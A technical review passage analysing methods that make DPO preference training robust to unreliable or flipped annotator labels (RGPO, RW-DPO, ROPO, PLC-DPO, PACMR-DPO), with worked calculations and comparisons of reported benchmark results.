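s = 1 − H(P), where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

H is the entropy of the split, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equal. The final weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1), and it multiplies the pair's DPO loss.

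By this formula, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an evenly divided one, so RGPO never gives a pair more than about 43% less influence than a unanimous pair. The weight also measures agreement rather than label reliability. If two annotators agree, the weight is 0.88 whether each is right 90% or 60% of the time, although their label is 99% likely to be correct in the first case and 69% in the second. For the votes A, B, B with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the weight is 0.51, almost the minimum. The annotator model has already calculated the probability that each label is correct, but RGPO uses it only to choose the winner, when it could also have used it as the weight or as a soft label.

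Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has four votes on each of 10,461 pairs, and on HelpSteer2, which has up to six ratings for each of 11,824 pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset and measured raw and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. This gave 12 comparisons with ordinary DPO. RGPO scored higher in ten, four of them by a statistically significant amount, and lower in the other two by about a point or less. The largest gain was 3 points. After ordinary DPO training on HelpSteer2, both models did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than they had before training, and RGPO recovered only part of Qwen's loss.

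The most informative results come from removing parts of the method. These are for Llama 3 on MultiPref.

| Version | Raw win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all annotators equal | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights without the annotator model | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Annotator model without the weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both (RGPO) | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

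The weights alone brought no useful improvement. Most of the gain in the length-corrected win rate came from the annotator model, which picks the winners and drops the ties. Adding the weights to the annotator model raised the win rate by about another point, but that may be noise, because Huang and colleagues used one random seed and Arena-Hard's sampling error is about 2 points. When they used the raw consistency s as the weight, so that evenly split pairs had almost no influence, the win rates fell to 39.1% and 35.5%, about the same as ordinary DPO. They suggest that the smaller weights weakened training as a whole. If so, rescaling the weights to an average of 1 would have made the comparison fairer.

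Dropping pairs may explain much of the remaining gain. When all annotators counted equally, 12% of MultiPref's pairs were ties, compared with 29% under the annotator model. RGPO drops ties, so it trains on 19% fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues credit cleaner data and adaptive weights for a cut of about 19% in training time, but having fewer pairs is enough to explain it. They also compared RGPO with a simpler filter that removed every vote whose annotator reported guessing or having low confidence. The filter reached 36.1% on the length-corrected measure, against RGPO's 38.3%, but it removed only 4% of the votes. A closer comparison would drop the most evenly split pairs until the dataset was the same size as RGPO's.

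RE-PO and RGPO give very different estimates of how reliable MultiPref's annotators are. RE-PO puts most of the 227 close to 1, with a tail of much lower values, while RGPO's scores average 0.65. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because RGPO calculates an annotator's accuracy separately for pairs where A is better, pairs where B is better and ties, then averages the three. Someone who recognises 80% of clear winners but only 30% of ties scores 0.63. RE-PO's estimates may also be too high, since they rely on a model that is learning to agree with the same labels. Neither set of numbers can be read as the share of labels an annotator gets right. RGPO's lowest scores are the least trustworthy, because Huang and colleagues found that they mostly belong to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

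Huang and colleagues also claim that their scores account for how difficult each annotator's pairs were. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model does not measure item difficulty, and recommends the GLAD model when difficulty varies. GLAD gives each annotator one number for ability and each item one for difficulty. This matters if some annotators receive harder pairs than others. Suppose two equally skilled people are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the first person's pairs are easy but only 20% of the second's are, the first is right 88% of the time and the second 67%. Dawid and Skene's model would tend to rate the second person as less reliable.

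HelpSteer2 has a more basic problem, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, so all the first ratings belong to "annotator 0", all the second ratings to "annotator 1", and so on. They argue that the positions capture real differences, since the estimated reliabilities range from 0.48 to 0.70 and some positions have consistently higher scores. However, these differences could also arise if the ratings were sorted when the dataset was compiled. If each position mixes many people, RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 can't come from identifying reliable annotators. They may come from dropping 2,388 additional pairs as ties.

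## How can a wrong label be found when each pair was labelled only once?

Many preference datasets have a single anonymous label for each pair, so there are no other votes to compare it with and no annotator's record to check. The only evidence left is what a model has learned from the rest of the data. If people chose the more accurate summary in thousands of similar pairs and one label favours the less accurate summary, that label looks suspicious.

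### What one label can reveal

Even a developer who knew exactly what people prefer couldn't identify every flipped label. Suppose she knows the true margin d between responses A and B, so a share σ(d) of people prefers A, and the label says B. The label may be flipped, but it may also be the honest choice of someone in the minority. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and intact labels are equally common, her best guess will be wrong with probability

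1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

This is 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3.

Flipped labels are normally in the minority, which makes them harder to identify. If 20% of labels are flipped, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a contradicting label is flipped are 0.25 × exp(|d|). At |d| = 1 the probability of a flip is 40%, so the label is still more likely to be intact. A flip is more likely than not only when |d| exceeds log 4, or 1.39, which means that more than 80% of people agree about the pair. At |d| = 3 the probability is 83%.

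Finding every flipped label is much harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins of order log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and at that margin only about one person in 20,000 would prefer the other response. Few real pairs are that one-sided, so a realistic method will miss some flipped labels and flag some intact ones. It also has to estimate the margins from the same faulty data.

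### RW-DPO gives every pair its own weight

Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, is the method that puts a reliability w inside the likelihood. Let h = tanh(m/2) measure how far the model agrees with the label. It runs from −1, when the model confidently contradicts the label, to +1, when it confidently agrees. Since σ(m) = (1 + h)/2, the probability of the recorded label becomes

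½ + (w − ½)h

As before, w = 1 gives ordinary DPO, w = ½ removes the pair's influence and w = 0 reverses the label.

The difficulty is estimating a separate w for each pair from one label. If h is even slightly negative, the recorded label is most probable at w = 0, so an unrestricted fit would reverse every label that the model disagrees with. RW-DPO prevents this by adding a penalty for distrust. The penalty depends on u = −log w, which is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls:

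penalty = λu − u²/(2a) while u is below aλ, and aλ²/2 from there on

Statisticians call this the minimax concave penalty. Its slope starts at λ, so a mild contradiction isn't enough to justify the penalty for lowering w, and w stays at exactly 1. The slope then declines to zero, after which lowering w further adds no penalty. The penalty for a full reversal is therefore finite, even though −log w is infinite at w = 0.

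Margins tend to grow during training, so a fixed penalty on raw margins would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO therefore divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, calculated from the median absolute deviation. Call the result z. The developer chooses a cut c in the same units, which sets λ = exp(c) − 1, and on the first round a pair keeps its full weight unless z is below −c. For pairs below the cut, the update formula simplifies to

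w = (1 − exp(−c)) / (1 − exp(−|z|))

With a cut of 0.85, a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.573/0.865 = 0.66, and a pair at z = −1 gets 0.91. Even a pair with an extreme contradiction keeps a weight of at least 0.57 in the first round.

When a pair's margin is near zero, a weight of 0.66 reduces its push towards the recorded label to about a third of the usual strength. The push is w − ½ instead of ½, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.16.

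The full RW-DPO procedure starts with ordinary DPO, with every weight set to 1. It then standardises the margins, updates the weights, continues training the policy with them, and repeats these steps. The penalty's slope is lower for pairs that have already lost weight, so they can lose more in later rounds. A second setting, the saturation weight exp(−aλ), at which the penalty stops rising, determines how far they fall. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.005 in their language-model runs. A pair whose z stayed at −2 would then go from a weight of 0.66 to 0.64 and stop there. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, repeated updates would take the weight of every pair below z = −1.87 to zero and reverse its label.

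The ordinary DPO run at the start matters because a model with the opposite preferences and weights of 1 − w fits the labels equally well. Starting from DPO and penalising distrust of the labels both favour the solution in which most labels are right.

### How many flipped labels does RW-DPO find?

Luo and colleagues tested the detection of wrong labels with simulated data and with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they trained for two epochs on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They counted a pair as flagged if its weight was below 1.

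| | Simulation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 5 to 10% | 10 to 30% |
| Flipped labels that RW-DPO flagged | 95% | 30 to 31% |
| Intact labels that it flagged | 0.8% | 11 to 13% |
| Flagged labels that were flipped | 91% | 24 to 50% |

The simulation was close to the best case. Flips occurred only where the true margin was at least 3.5, so even someone who knew the true margins might find that only about 97% of the flipped labels contradicted them. RW-DPO's 95% is close to that ceiling. A much simpler method, which fits a logistic regression and trims the pairs that fit worst, did about as well, flagging 94% of flipped labels and only 0.4% of intact ones. Luo and colleagues also tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer with noisy labels may not have.

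In another simulation, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as length might sway annotators. The error, measured as the angle between the estimated and true preferences, was 0.153 with correct labels. With flipped labels, it was 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO had the smallest error of the methods compared, but it removed only about 6% of the error that the flips had added.

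The margins of a real language model separated flipped from intact labels much less clearly. At a flip rate of 20%, the detection rates above imply that RW-DPO flagged about 1,200 of the 3,970 flipped labels, along with roughly 1,900 intact ones. Some of those 1,900 may have been real errors, because Luo and colleagues treated every original UltraFeedback label as correct. If the original labels were all correct, reversing every flagged label would raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 23%, while dropping the flagged pairs would lower it to about 16%.

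Reversing flagged labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Dropping them lowers the flip rate among the remaining labels if the flagged ones are wrong more often than average. RW-DPO's settings for the language model rule out reversal, and flagged pairs keep a weight of at least 0.54, which seems sensible given these numbers.

Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO can recover both the preferences and the clearly flipped labels when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that:

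- the margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features
- every label is either fully reliable or fully reversed
- preferences become more clear-cut as the dataset grows, with a strength that increases faster than log n
- the cut shrinks towards zero
- the first DPO fit points in nearly the right direction

A variant of the proof allows a fixed cut, but only with settings that permit reversal, so it doesn't cover the language-model runs either. The theory's bound on the error also more than triples with each round, so it gives little reason to keep repeating the updates.

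### ROPO drops the pairs that fit worst

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the simpler approach of discarding suspicious pairs. Its method, Robust Preference Optimization, alternates between training the model and removing a fixed share of pairs, usually the 20% with the highest loss. The removal rule comes from an optimisation problem in which each pair can have any weight from 0 to 1 and the weights must add up to the number of pairs to keep. The best solution gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest.

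Using loss to find wrong labels works only if flipped labels have higher losses than intact ones, which can fail when preferences are close. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and annotators flip 30% of labels. Then 54% of the recorded labels favour A, and a model that fits them perfectly has a loss of 0.62 on an intact label for A and 0.78 on one flipped to B. If the model underestimates A's share of the recorded labels by just over 4 points, the flipped label has the lower loss.

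Liang and colleagues therefore change the loss as well. ROPO adds 14 parts of σ(−m) to one part of the DPO loss and rescales the total. Since σ(−m) is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label, minimising its average does the same as Dr. DPO at its default setting. The σ(−m) term therefore shares Dr. DPO's resistance to random flips, but also its tendency to turn a 51% majority into certainty, which is one reason for keeping some of the DPO loss. The size of ROPO's gradient with respect to m is close to 1 at m = 0 but falls to 0.58 at m = −2 and 0.31 at m = −4, whereas in ordinary DPO it keeps rising as the model disagrees more strongly with the label.

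Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a summarisation dataset after flipping some of its labels. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels when the model was trained with ROPO, compared with about 34% when it was trained with DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they would rank any one model's pairs in the same order. The improvement must therefore come from how ROPO trains the model. The model trained with DPO had begun to fit the flipped labels, and the gap between its losses on flipped and intact labels narrowed as training went on.

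Four in ten of the pairs that ROPO singled out had intact labels. To avoid losing the prompts from discarded pairs, ROPO has the model write new responses to each one, pairs them with the original responses and labels the original as better. It then adds the new pair with the lowest loss, which is the one whose label best matches the model's current ranking. The assumption that an old response beats a new one becomes less reliable as the model improves.

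The developer also has to guess what share of pairs to drop. If only 5% of labels are flipped and the developer drops 20% of pairs, at least three-quarters of the discarded labels are right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that future versions adapt the share to the data.

### PLC-DPO sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied

If a label is known to be flipped, the opposite label is right, so discarding it wastes information. *PLC-DPO* (Posterior Label Correction DPO; Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) is designed to use that information. It also allows for ties, which RW-DPO and ROPO don't model separately.

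PLC-DPO standardises each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, which gives a value z. It then scores three possible states for the pair. The "clean" score rises with z, the "flipped" score falls with z, and the "tied" score is highest at z = 0. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the three states start with equal odds and both temperature settings are 1, a pair at z = −1 gets shares of 11% clean, 79% flipped and 11% tied. The clean share weights a loss that reinforces the label, the flipped share weights one that reverses it, and the tied share weights one that pulls the margin towards zero.

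PLC-DPO limits early mistakes in two ways. It begins training with ordinary DPO, and afterwards it mixes in its corrections only to the extent that one state dominates. A pair whose states have equal shares continues to train as in DPO.

PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, so a pair can have a negative z even when the model favours its recorded label. If the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 2 has z = −1. PLC-DPO treats this pair as mostly flipped in the example above, although the model gives the recorded label a probability of 88%. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it would leave the pair alone. However, RW-DPO can't flag anything once the model favours every recorded label, whereas PLC-DPO can still flag the labels that fit relatively badly.

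Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a training set and found an average flipped share of 0.47 for those pairs and 0.20 for the others. A flipped pair had a higher flipped share than an unflipped one 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues warn that these shares aren't probabilities. In a test that targeted hard pairs, the flipped share across the dataset was 26.5% when only 5% of labels were deliberately flipped, and 47% when 30% were.

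Luo and colleagues got a less favourable result for PLC-DPO when they calculated how much weight its loss put on the reversed label of each pair. Flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of this weight. In RW-DPO they received 1.7 to 2.6 times their share, although the two methods had similar win rates. The disagreement with Cho's team may be partly due to timing, because the 73% figure uses evidence from the whole of training, while Luo's team used the final model, which had had more time to fit the flipped labels. Each team was also comparing its own method with a rival's, so an independent measurement would be useful.

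The tied state only weakly separates ties from other pairs. When Cho and colleagues ran PLC-DPO on MultiPref, the average tied share was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. When they added pairs with exactly equal scores to UltraFeedback, the tied share ranked an equal pair above an ordinary one 62% of the time. The flipped share detected these ties better, ranking the equal pair higher 66% of the time.

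### FA-DPO looks for conditions in which labels go wrong

FA-DPO, as Luo and colleagues describe it, uses a logistic regression on known features of each pair to estimate the chance that its label was flipped. If those features include the type of question, the regression could learn a separate flip rate for each type instead of a single overall rate.

Pooling thousands of pairs in this way can reveal a pattern that no single label could. But Luo and colleagues note that the estimates are consistent only if the regression describes the flips correctly. If annotators' errors depend on fluency and nobody has measured it, the regression will average over those errors. And if people often choose longer answers, it may be impossible to tell from the labels alone whether they prefer the length or are misled by it.

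### PACMR-DPO learns its weights from reworded prompts

All of these methods use a formula chosen in advance. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) instead train a small neural network to choose the weights. DPO implies a score for each response, β log(π/π₀), and the network takes the sum and difference of the pair's two scores as inputs. The difference is the margin, and the sum may reflect the pair's overall quality.

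Training the network requires a measure of how good its weights are. Earlier methods used a small set of clean labels, but PACMR-DPO uses the idea that rewording a prompt shouldn't change which response is better. It rewords each prompt by translating it from English into Chinese and back, and leaves the responses unchanged. If the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being preferred under the original prompt, that preference becomes a temporary label. A loss then measures how well the model's prediction under the reworded prompt matches this label.

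In each training step, PACMR-DPO first makes a trial update of the model with the current pair weights. It then measures the consistency loss and estimates which training pairs help to reduce it. The network learns to give those pairs more weight, and the real update uses the revised weights. Computing the estimate exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Qu and colleagues shift the parameters slightly in both directions and compare each pair's loss.

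They also prove that learned weights can make DPO recover the preferences it would have learned from clean labels. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and random flips reduce A's share of the labels to 74%. Giving each label for A about 3.2 times the weight of each label for B restores the 90%, through the same log(a/b) shift as before. But the proof assumes clean labels guide the network, so it doesn't apply to PACMR-DPO, which uses a consistency loss instead of clean labels.

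Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's HH dialogues, with 20, 30 or 40% of labels randomly flipped. The last column below is calculated from the average weights.

| Task | Flip rate | Average weight, intact labels | Average weight, flipped labels | Flipped labels' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
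| Summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the weights halve the flipped labels' influence. On dialogue with 40% flipped, they make almost no difference.

GPT-5.1 compared each trained model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The win-score in the next table is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means as many wins as losses against the DPO model. "Fixed weight" multiplies each pair's loss by σ(m), and "clean sample" trains the same weighting network on clean labels.

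| Task and flip rate | PACMR-DPO | Dr. DPO | rDPO | Fixed weight | Clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Summaries, 30% | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Summaries, 40% | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.53 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.59 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

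Each score has a sampling error of about 0.025. PACMR-DPO clearly beats both Dr. DPO and rDPO on dialogue at 30% and probably on summaries at 40%, but its lead in the other four rows could be due to chance. On dialogue at 40%, it won 40.6% of comparisons with DPO, lost about 17% and tied the rest. rDPO won slightly more, at 41.4%. PACMR-DPO was better than DPO there, but no better than methods that aren't designed to identify wrong labels.

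PACMR-DPO's gains don't closely track how well it detects flipped labels. Its weights separated flipped from intact labels best on summaries with 20% of labels flipped, where it had no clear lead, and much less well on dialogue with 30% flipped, where its lead was largest. The results also depend on the 60% confidence threshold. Raising it to 70% on summaries with 20% flipped lowers the win-score to 1.34, below Dr. DPO's.

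Consistency did about as well overall as clean labels, which is encouraging. Qu and colleagues suggest that their clean sample may not have represented the full dataset. However, all the flips in these tests were random, and clean labels should have the greatest advantage when annotators make the same mistakes.

### A model that learned from wrong labels then judges them

Except perhaps for FA-DPO, these methods judge labels mainly by the preferences of a model trained on those same labels. If flips are random and intact labels outnumber them, the model can still learn the majority pattern and be used to find the labels that break it. Luo and colleagues argue that random flips make the first DPO fit underconfident but, with sufficiently symmetric data, leave its direction unchanged. They haven't proved this for the setting of their main theorem.

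The approach can fail completely when labelling errors follow a pattern. Suppose the more fluent of two answers is also the more accurate in 80% of pairs, and annotators always choose the more fluent one. Then 20% of the labels are wrong, but a model that prefers fluent answers fits all of them. RW-DPO finds no contradictions and leaves every weight at 1. ROPO still drops a fifth of the pairs, but it drops those whose answers the model rates closest in fluency. Luo and colleagues describe a general version of this case and conclude that RW-DPO would stay close to the wrong preferences it started with.

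The damage is greater on questions that annotators usually get wrong, as in the earlier case where 60% of labels favoured a fluent but false answer. On these questions, the model contradicts the correct labels, so dropping those labels leaves only wrong ones, and reversing them makes every label wrong.

Memorisation causes the opposite problem, because a model that has fitted every flipped label no longer contradicts any of them. The best time to judge labels is therefore after the model has learned the general pattern but before it has memorised the exceptions. This time probably varies between models. Liang and colleagues found that flipped labels became harder to distinguish as DPO training continued. With RW-DPO, however, the share of flags that were correct rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two, although Luo and colleagues also used a different cut-off for the longer runs.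 RW-DPO reduces the influence of labels it has already flagged, which should slow their memorisation.

A developer can avoid most of the memorisation problem by splitting the dataset in two and checking the labels in each half with a model trained on the other. But if annotators make the same mistakes in both halves, both models will learn them.

Cho and colleagues tested whether early mistakes reinforce themselves. When they lengthened the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training, the chance of ranking a flipped label above an unflipped one rose only from 73.1% to 73.4%. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all corrections. This is good evidence that the method doesn't reinforce the random errors of an undertrained model. The test reveals little about shared errors, because the longer initial period used the same labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that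 margins may mislead when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors.

Consistency across prompts has the same weakness, because a model that always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice however PACMR-DPO rewords the question.

### What outside evidence adds

An outside judge, such as a reward model trained on other data, can help find wrong labels without relying on the model trained on those labels, provided its errors differ from the annotators'. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right and the model being trained contradicts it with a margin of −1. If we treat the margin as independent evidence, as RE-PO does, the label's log-odds are 1.39 − 1 = 0.39, or a probability of 60%. If an outside judge that is right 80% of the time also contradicts the label, the log-odds fall by another 1.39 and the probability drops to 27%. But if both the judge and the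 model wrongly favour the same response because of its length, the second contradiction adds little or no evidence, and 27% is far too low.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on 8,000 pairs not used in training. Skywork disagreed with 22.9% of the original UltraFeedback labels. In comparisons between a label that Skywork disagreed with and one that it agreed with, PLC-DPO gave the label it disagreed with a higher flipped share 78% of the time. This suggests that the flipped share reflects more than the quirks of one model, but it doesn't show how often either was right. Most of the win rates for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are also based on Skywork's judgements, so a preference that it shares with these methods could make their corrections and their final results look better than they are.

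Liang and colleagues avoid outside judges because they require extra computation and because a reward model may be wrong in an unfamiliar field. A developer who has one carefully labelled dataset and one noisy one can instead improve the first fit by training on the careful set before judging labels in the noisy one. This should help most when the two cover similar subjects, since a model trained on preferences about summaries may be poor at judging labels on medical advice.

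A small clean sample is more useful for checking the corrections than for training. If experts examine 200 flagged labels and find that 80 are wrong, the developer can estimate the method's precision at 40%, give or take about 7 points. If 20% of all labels are wrong, she should then drop or down-weight the flagged pairs but not reverse them, since most of them are correct. She should also have the experts examine some labels that the method accepted, because mistakes shared by the annotators and the model will mostly be among those. It also helps to check each type of question separately where possible, because a method could be right about 70% of its flags overall and still mostly flag correct labels on the questions that annotators usually get wrong.

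## How does treating doubtful pairs differently change the trained policy?

Once a method has flagged a pair as doubtful, training can drop it, reverse its label or give it less weight. All three are meant to improve the model, but finding more wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better one. Luo and colleagues tested how well several methods find flipped labels and how good the resulting models are. Their results suggest that much of the improvement comes from something other than finding errors.

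### Five methods on the same flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared the methods using the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs they used in their detection test. They used the training recipe and evaluation code that PLC-DPO's developers released, with β = 0.01. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random and ran each setting with three random seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer would normally have to guess.

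Each trained model then answered 2,000 prompts. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared these answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO for two epochs on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the model is as good as clean-label DPO.

| Method | Epochs | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| PLC-DPO | 1 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
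| RW-DPO | 1 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| DPO | 2 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 2 | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 2 | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 2 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 2 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate, while DPO's win rate fell by more than 15 points. The two leading methods averaged 54.0 and 54.1 over the three noisy settings, which makes them indistinguishable. RW-DPO's apparent improvement as flips increase is probably noise, since its standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points at 30% flips.

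After one epoch, by contrast, RW-DPO lost 17 points and PLC-DPO lost 16 when 30% of the labels were flipped, compared with 11 for DPO. Both still led DPO, but their lead shrank from about 11 points to 5 or 6. Whatever protects these methods from flipped labels had little effect until the second epoch.

### Random flips act like a shorter training run

A calculation accounts for most of DPO's losses. Early in training, all margins are near zero, so every pair's gradient has a weight of about one half. A flipped pair's gradient points the wrong way and cancels that of a correct pair. If a share e of labels is flipped, the net gradient is therefore 1 − 2e times what it would be with clean labels, and one epoch of noisy training should achieve about as much as 1 − 2e epochs of clean training. The table lists DPO's eight results in order of this equivalent amount of clean training.

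| Epochs | Flip rate | Equivalent clean epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0 |

The win rate rises smoothly with the number of equivalent clean epochs, and the two settings equivalent to 0.8 epochs score within a point of each other. This suggests that random flips mostly slowed DPO down and didn't teach the model many wrong preferences, although the results come from one model on one dataset and the calculation ignores the changing learning rate.

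DPO was also far from converged when training stopped. With clean labels, its win rate rose by 12 points in the second epoch, compared with 4 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO may just reach a plateau in the low fifties sooner, and DPO would reach it too with more training. Training DPO for longer on the flipped labels would test this. By the calculation above, it would need five epochs at a flip rate of 30% to match two epochs on clean labels, though by then it might have started to memorise the flips. Luo and colleagues gave every method the same number of epochs, so their comparison can't distinguish faster training from a better final policy.

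### Why error-finding can't explain most of the gain

RW-DPO reached 55.1% at a flip rate of 30%, even though it missed many of the added flips. If it had found every flip and removed its effect, it would have matched clean-label DPO at 50%.

Luo and colleagues define RW-DPO's correction of a pair as 1 − w, where w is the pair's reliability weight. At 30% flips, the average correction was 5%, and flipped pairs received 51% of the total correction, so RW-DPO weakened correct and flipped labels by almost equal amounts overall. While margins are small, this lowers the flipped labels' share of the total training signal from 30% to about 28%. Judging by DPO's results at 20 and 30% flips, this change should improve performance by less than 2 points, but RW-DPO outperformed DPO by more than 20.

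PLC-DPO is stronger evidence for the same point. Luo and colleagues put its average correction at 10 to 12%, and flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of it in the final model. Even if PLC-DPO targeted flipped pairs better earlier in training, it's hard to see why it would do as well as RW-DPO if accurate targeting were what mattered.

The models' accuracy on held-out pairs after two epochs is also evidence against the error-finding explanation. A model that has learned people's preferences better should more often rank two responses in the order given by their unflipped labels.

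| Method | Win rate, no flips | Accuracy, no flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Accuracy, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | – | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | – | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 65.1 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

When 30% of the labels are flipped, the methods with higher win rates have lower accuracies, apart from a negligible difference between PLC-DPO and RW-DPO. Luo and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't track the quality of generated answers here. That may be right, since a model can rank other models' responses badly and still write good ones. If so, the higher win rates aren't evidence that a method learned the preferences more accurately.

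More likely, both methods move the model faster in the direction it is already going. Suppose all pairs pull along a single line and the model's ranking matches 65% of correct labels, roughly its accuracy in these tests. With no flips, the matching pairs push the model forward by 0.325 on average and the others push it back by 0.175, for a net push of 0.15. With 30% of labels flipped, its ranking matches only 56% of them and the net push falls to 0.06. RW-DPO weakens pairs whose labels don't match the model's ranking, whether or not those labels are wrong. Its average correction was 3% with no flips and 5% with 30% flipped, which would raise the net push from 0.15 to 0.18 and from 0.06 to 0.11. The speed-up is about 20% with no flips and 80% with 30% flipped.

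This picture is crude, and 0.11 is still below the 0.15 of clean-label DPO, so it leaves some of the gain unexplained. But it explains the fall in accuracy, because a model that gets less opposition also becomes more confident where it is wrong. It also fits Luo and colleagues' remark that down-weighting makes the margins larger at each refit. Larger margins mean the model has moved further from the reference policy.

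One of two other possible explanations is that UltraFeedback already contained errors, which would explain why both methods beat DPO by 3 or 4 points with no added flips. Skywork disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels and was also the judge, so correcting those labels could well have raised the win rate. But Skywork agreed with the other 77%, so a model that learned Skywork's preferences more closely should usually have become more accurate on held-out labels, not less. Existing errors may have contributed, but they probably aren't the main cause.

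Regularisation, in the sense of holding the model back from extreme confidence, seems the least likely of the three explanations here, because cDPO limits confidence most directly and had the lowest win rate. But in VPO's tests on LLaMA, where ordinary DPO had made the model worse, uniform soft labels helped a great deal. Whether restraining a model helps probably depends on whether DPO has changed it too much or too little.

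Researchers know which labels they flipped, so they could settle much of this with a small experiment. They could let RW-DPO reduce the weight of contradicted pairs only when the label is intact, and leave every flipped pair at full weight. If most of the gain remained, that part couldn't have come from finding the added flips.

### The same methods on unflipped data

Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, ran a wider comparison without adding any flipped labels. They trained several models on UltraFeedback and compared each method with one epoch of DPO. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5%, and the next-best method's was 55.5%. The table shows results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, where 50 means no better than DPO.

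| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 44.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| rDPO | 49.7 | 45.3 | 48.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 47.1 | 47.5 | 47.3 |
| RE-PO | 51.6 | 48.8 | 42.6 |
| RSO | 50.3 | 59.8 | 56.5 |
| ROPO | 52.6 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 57.7 | 61.2 | 61.4 |

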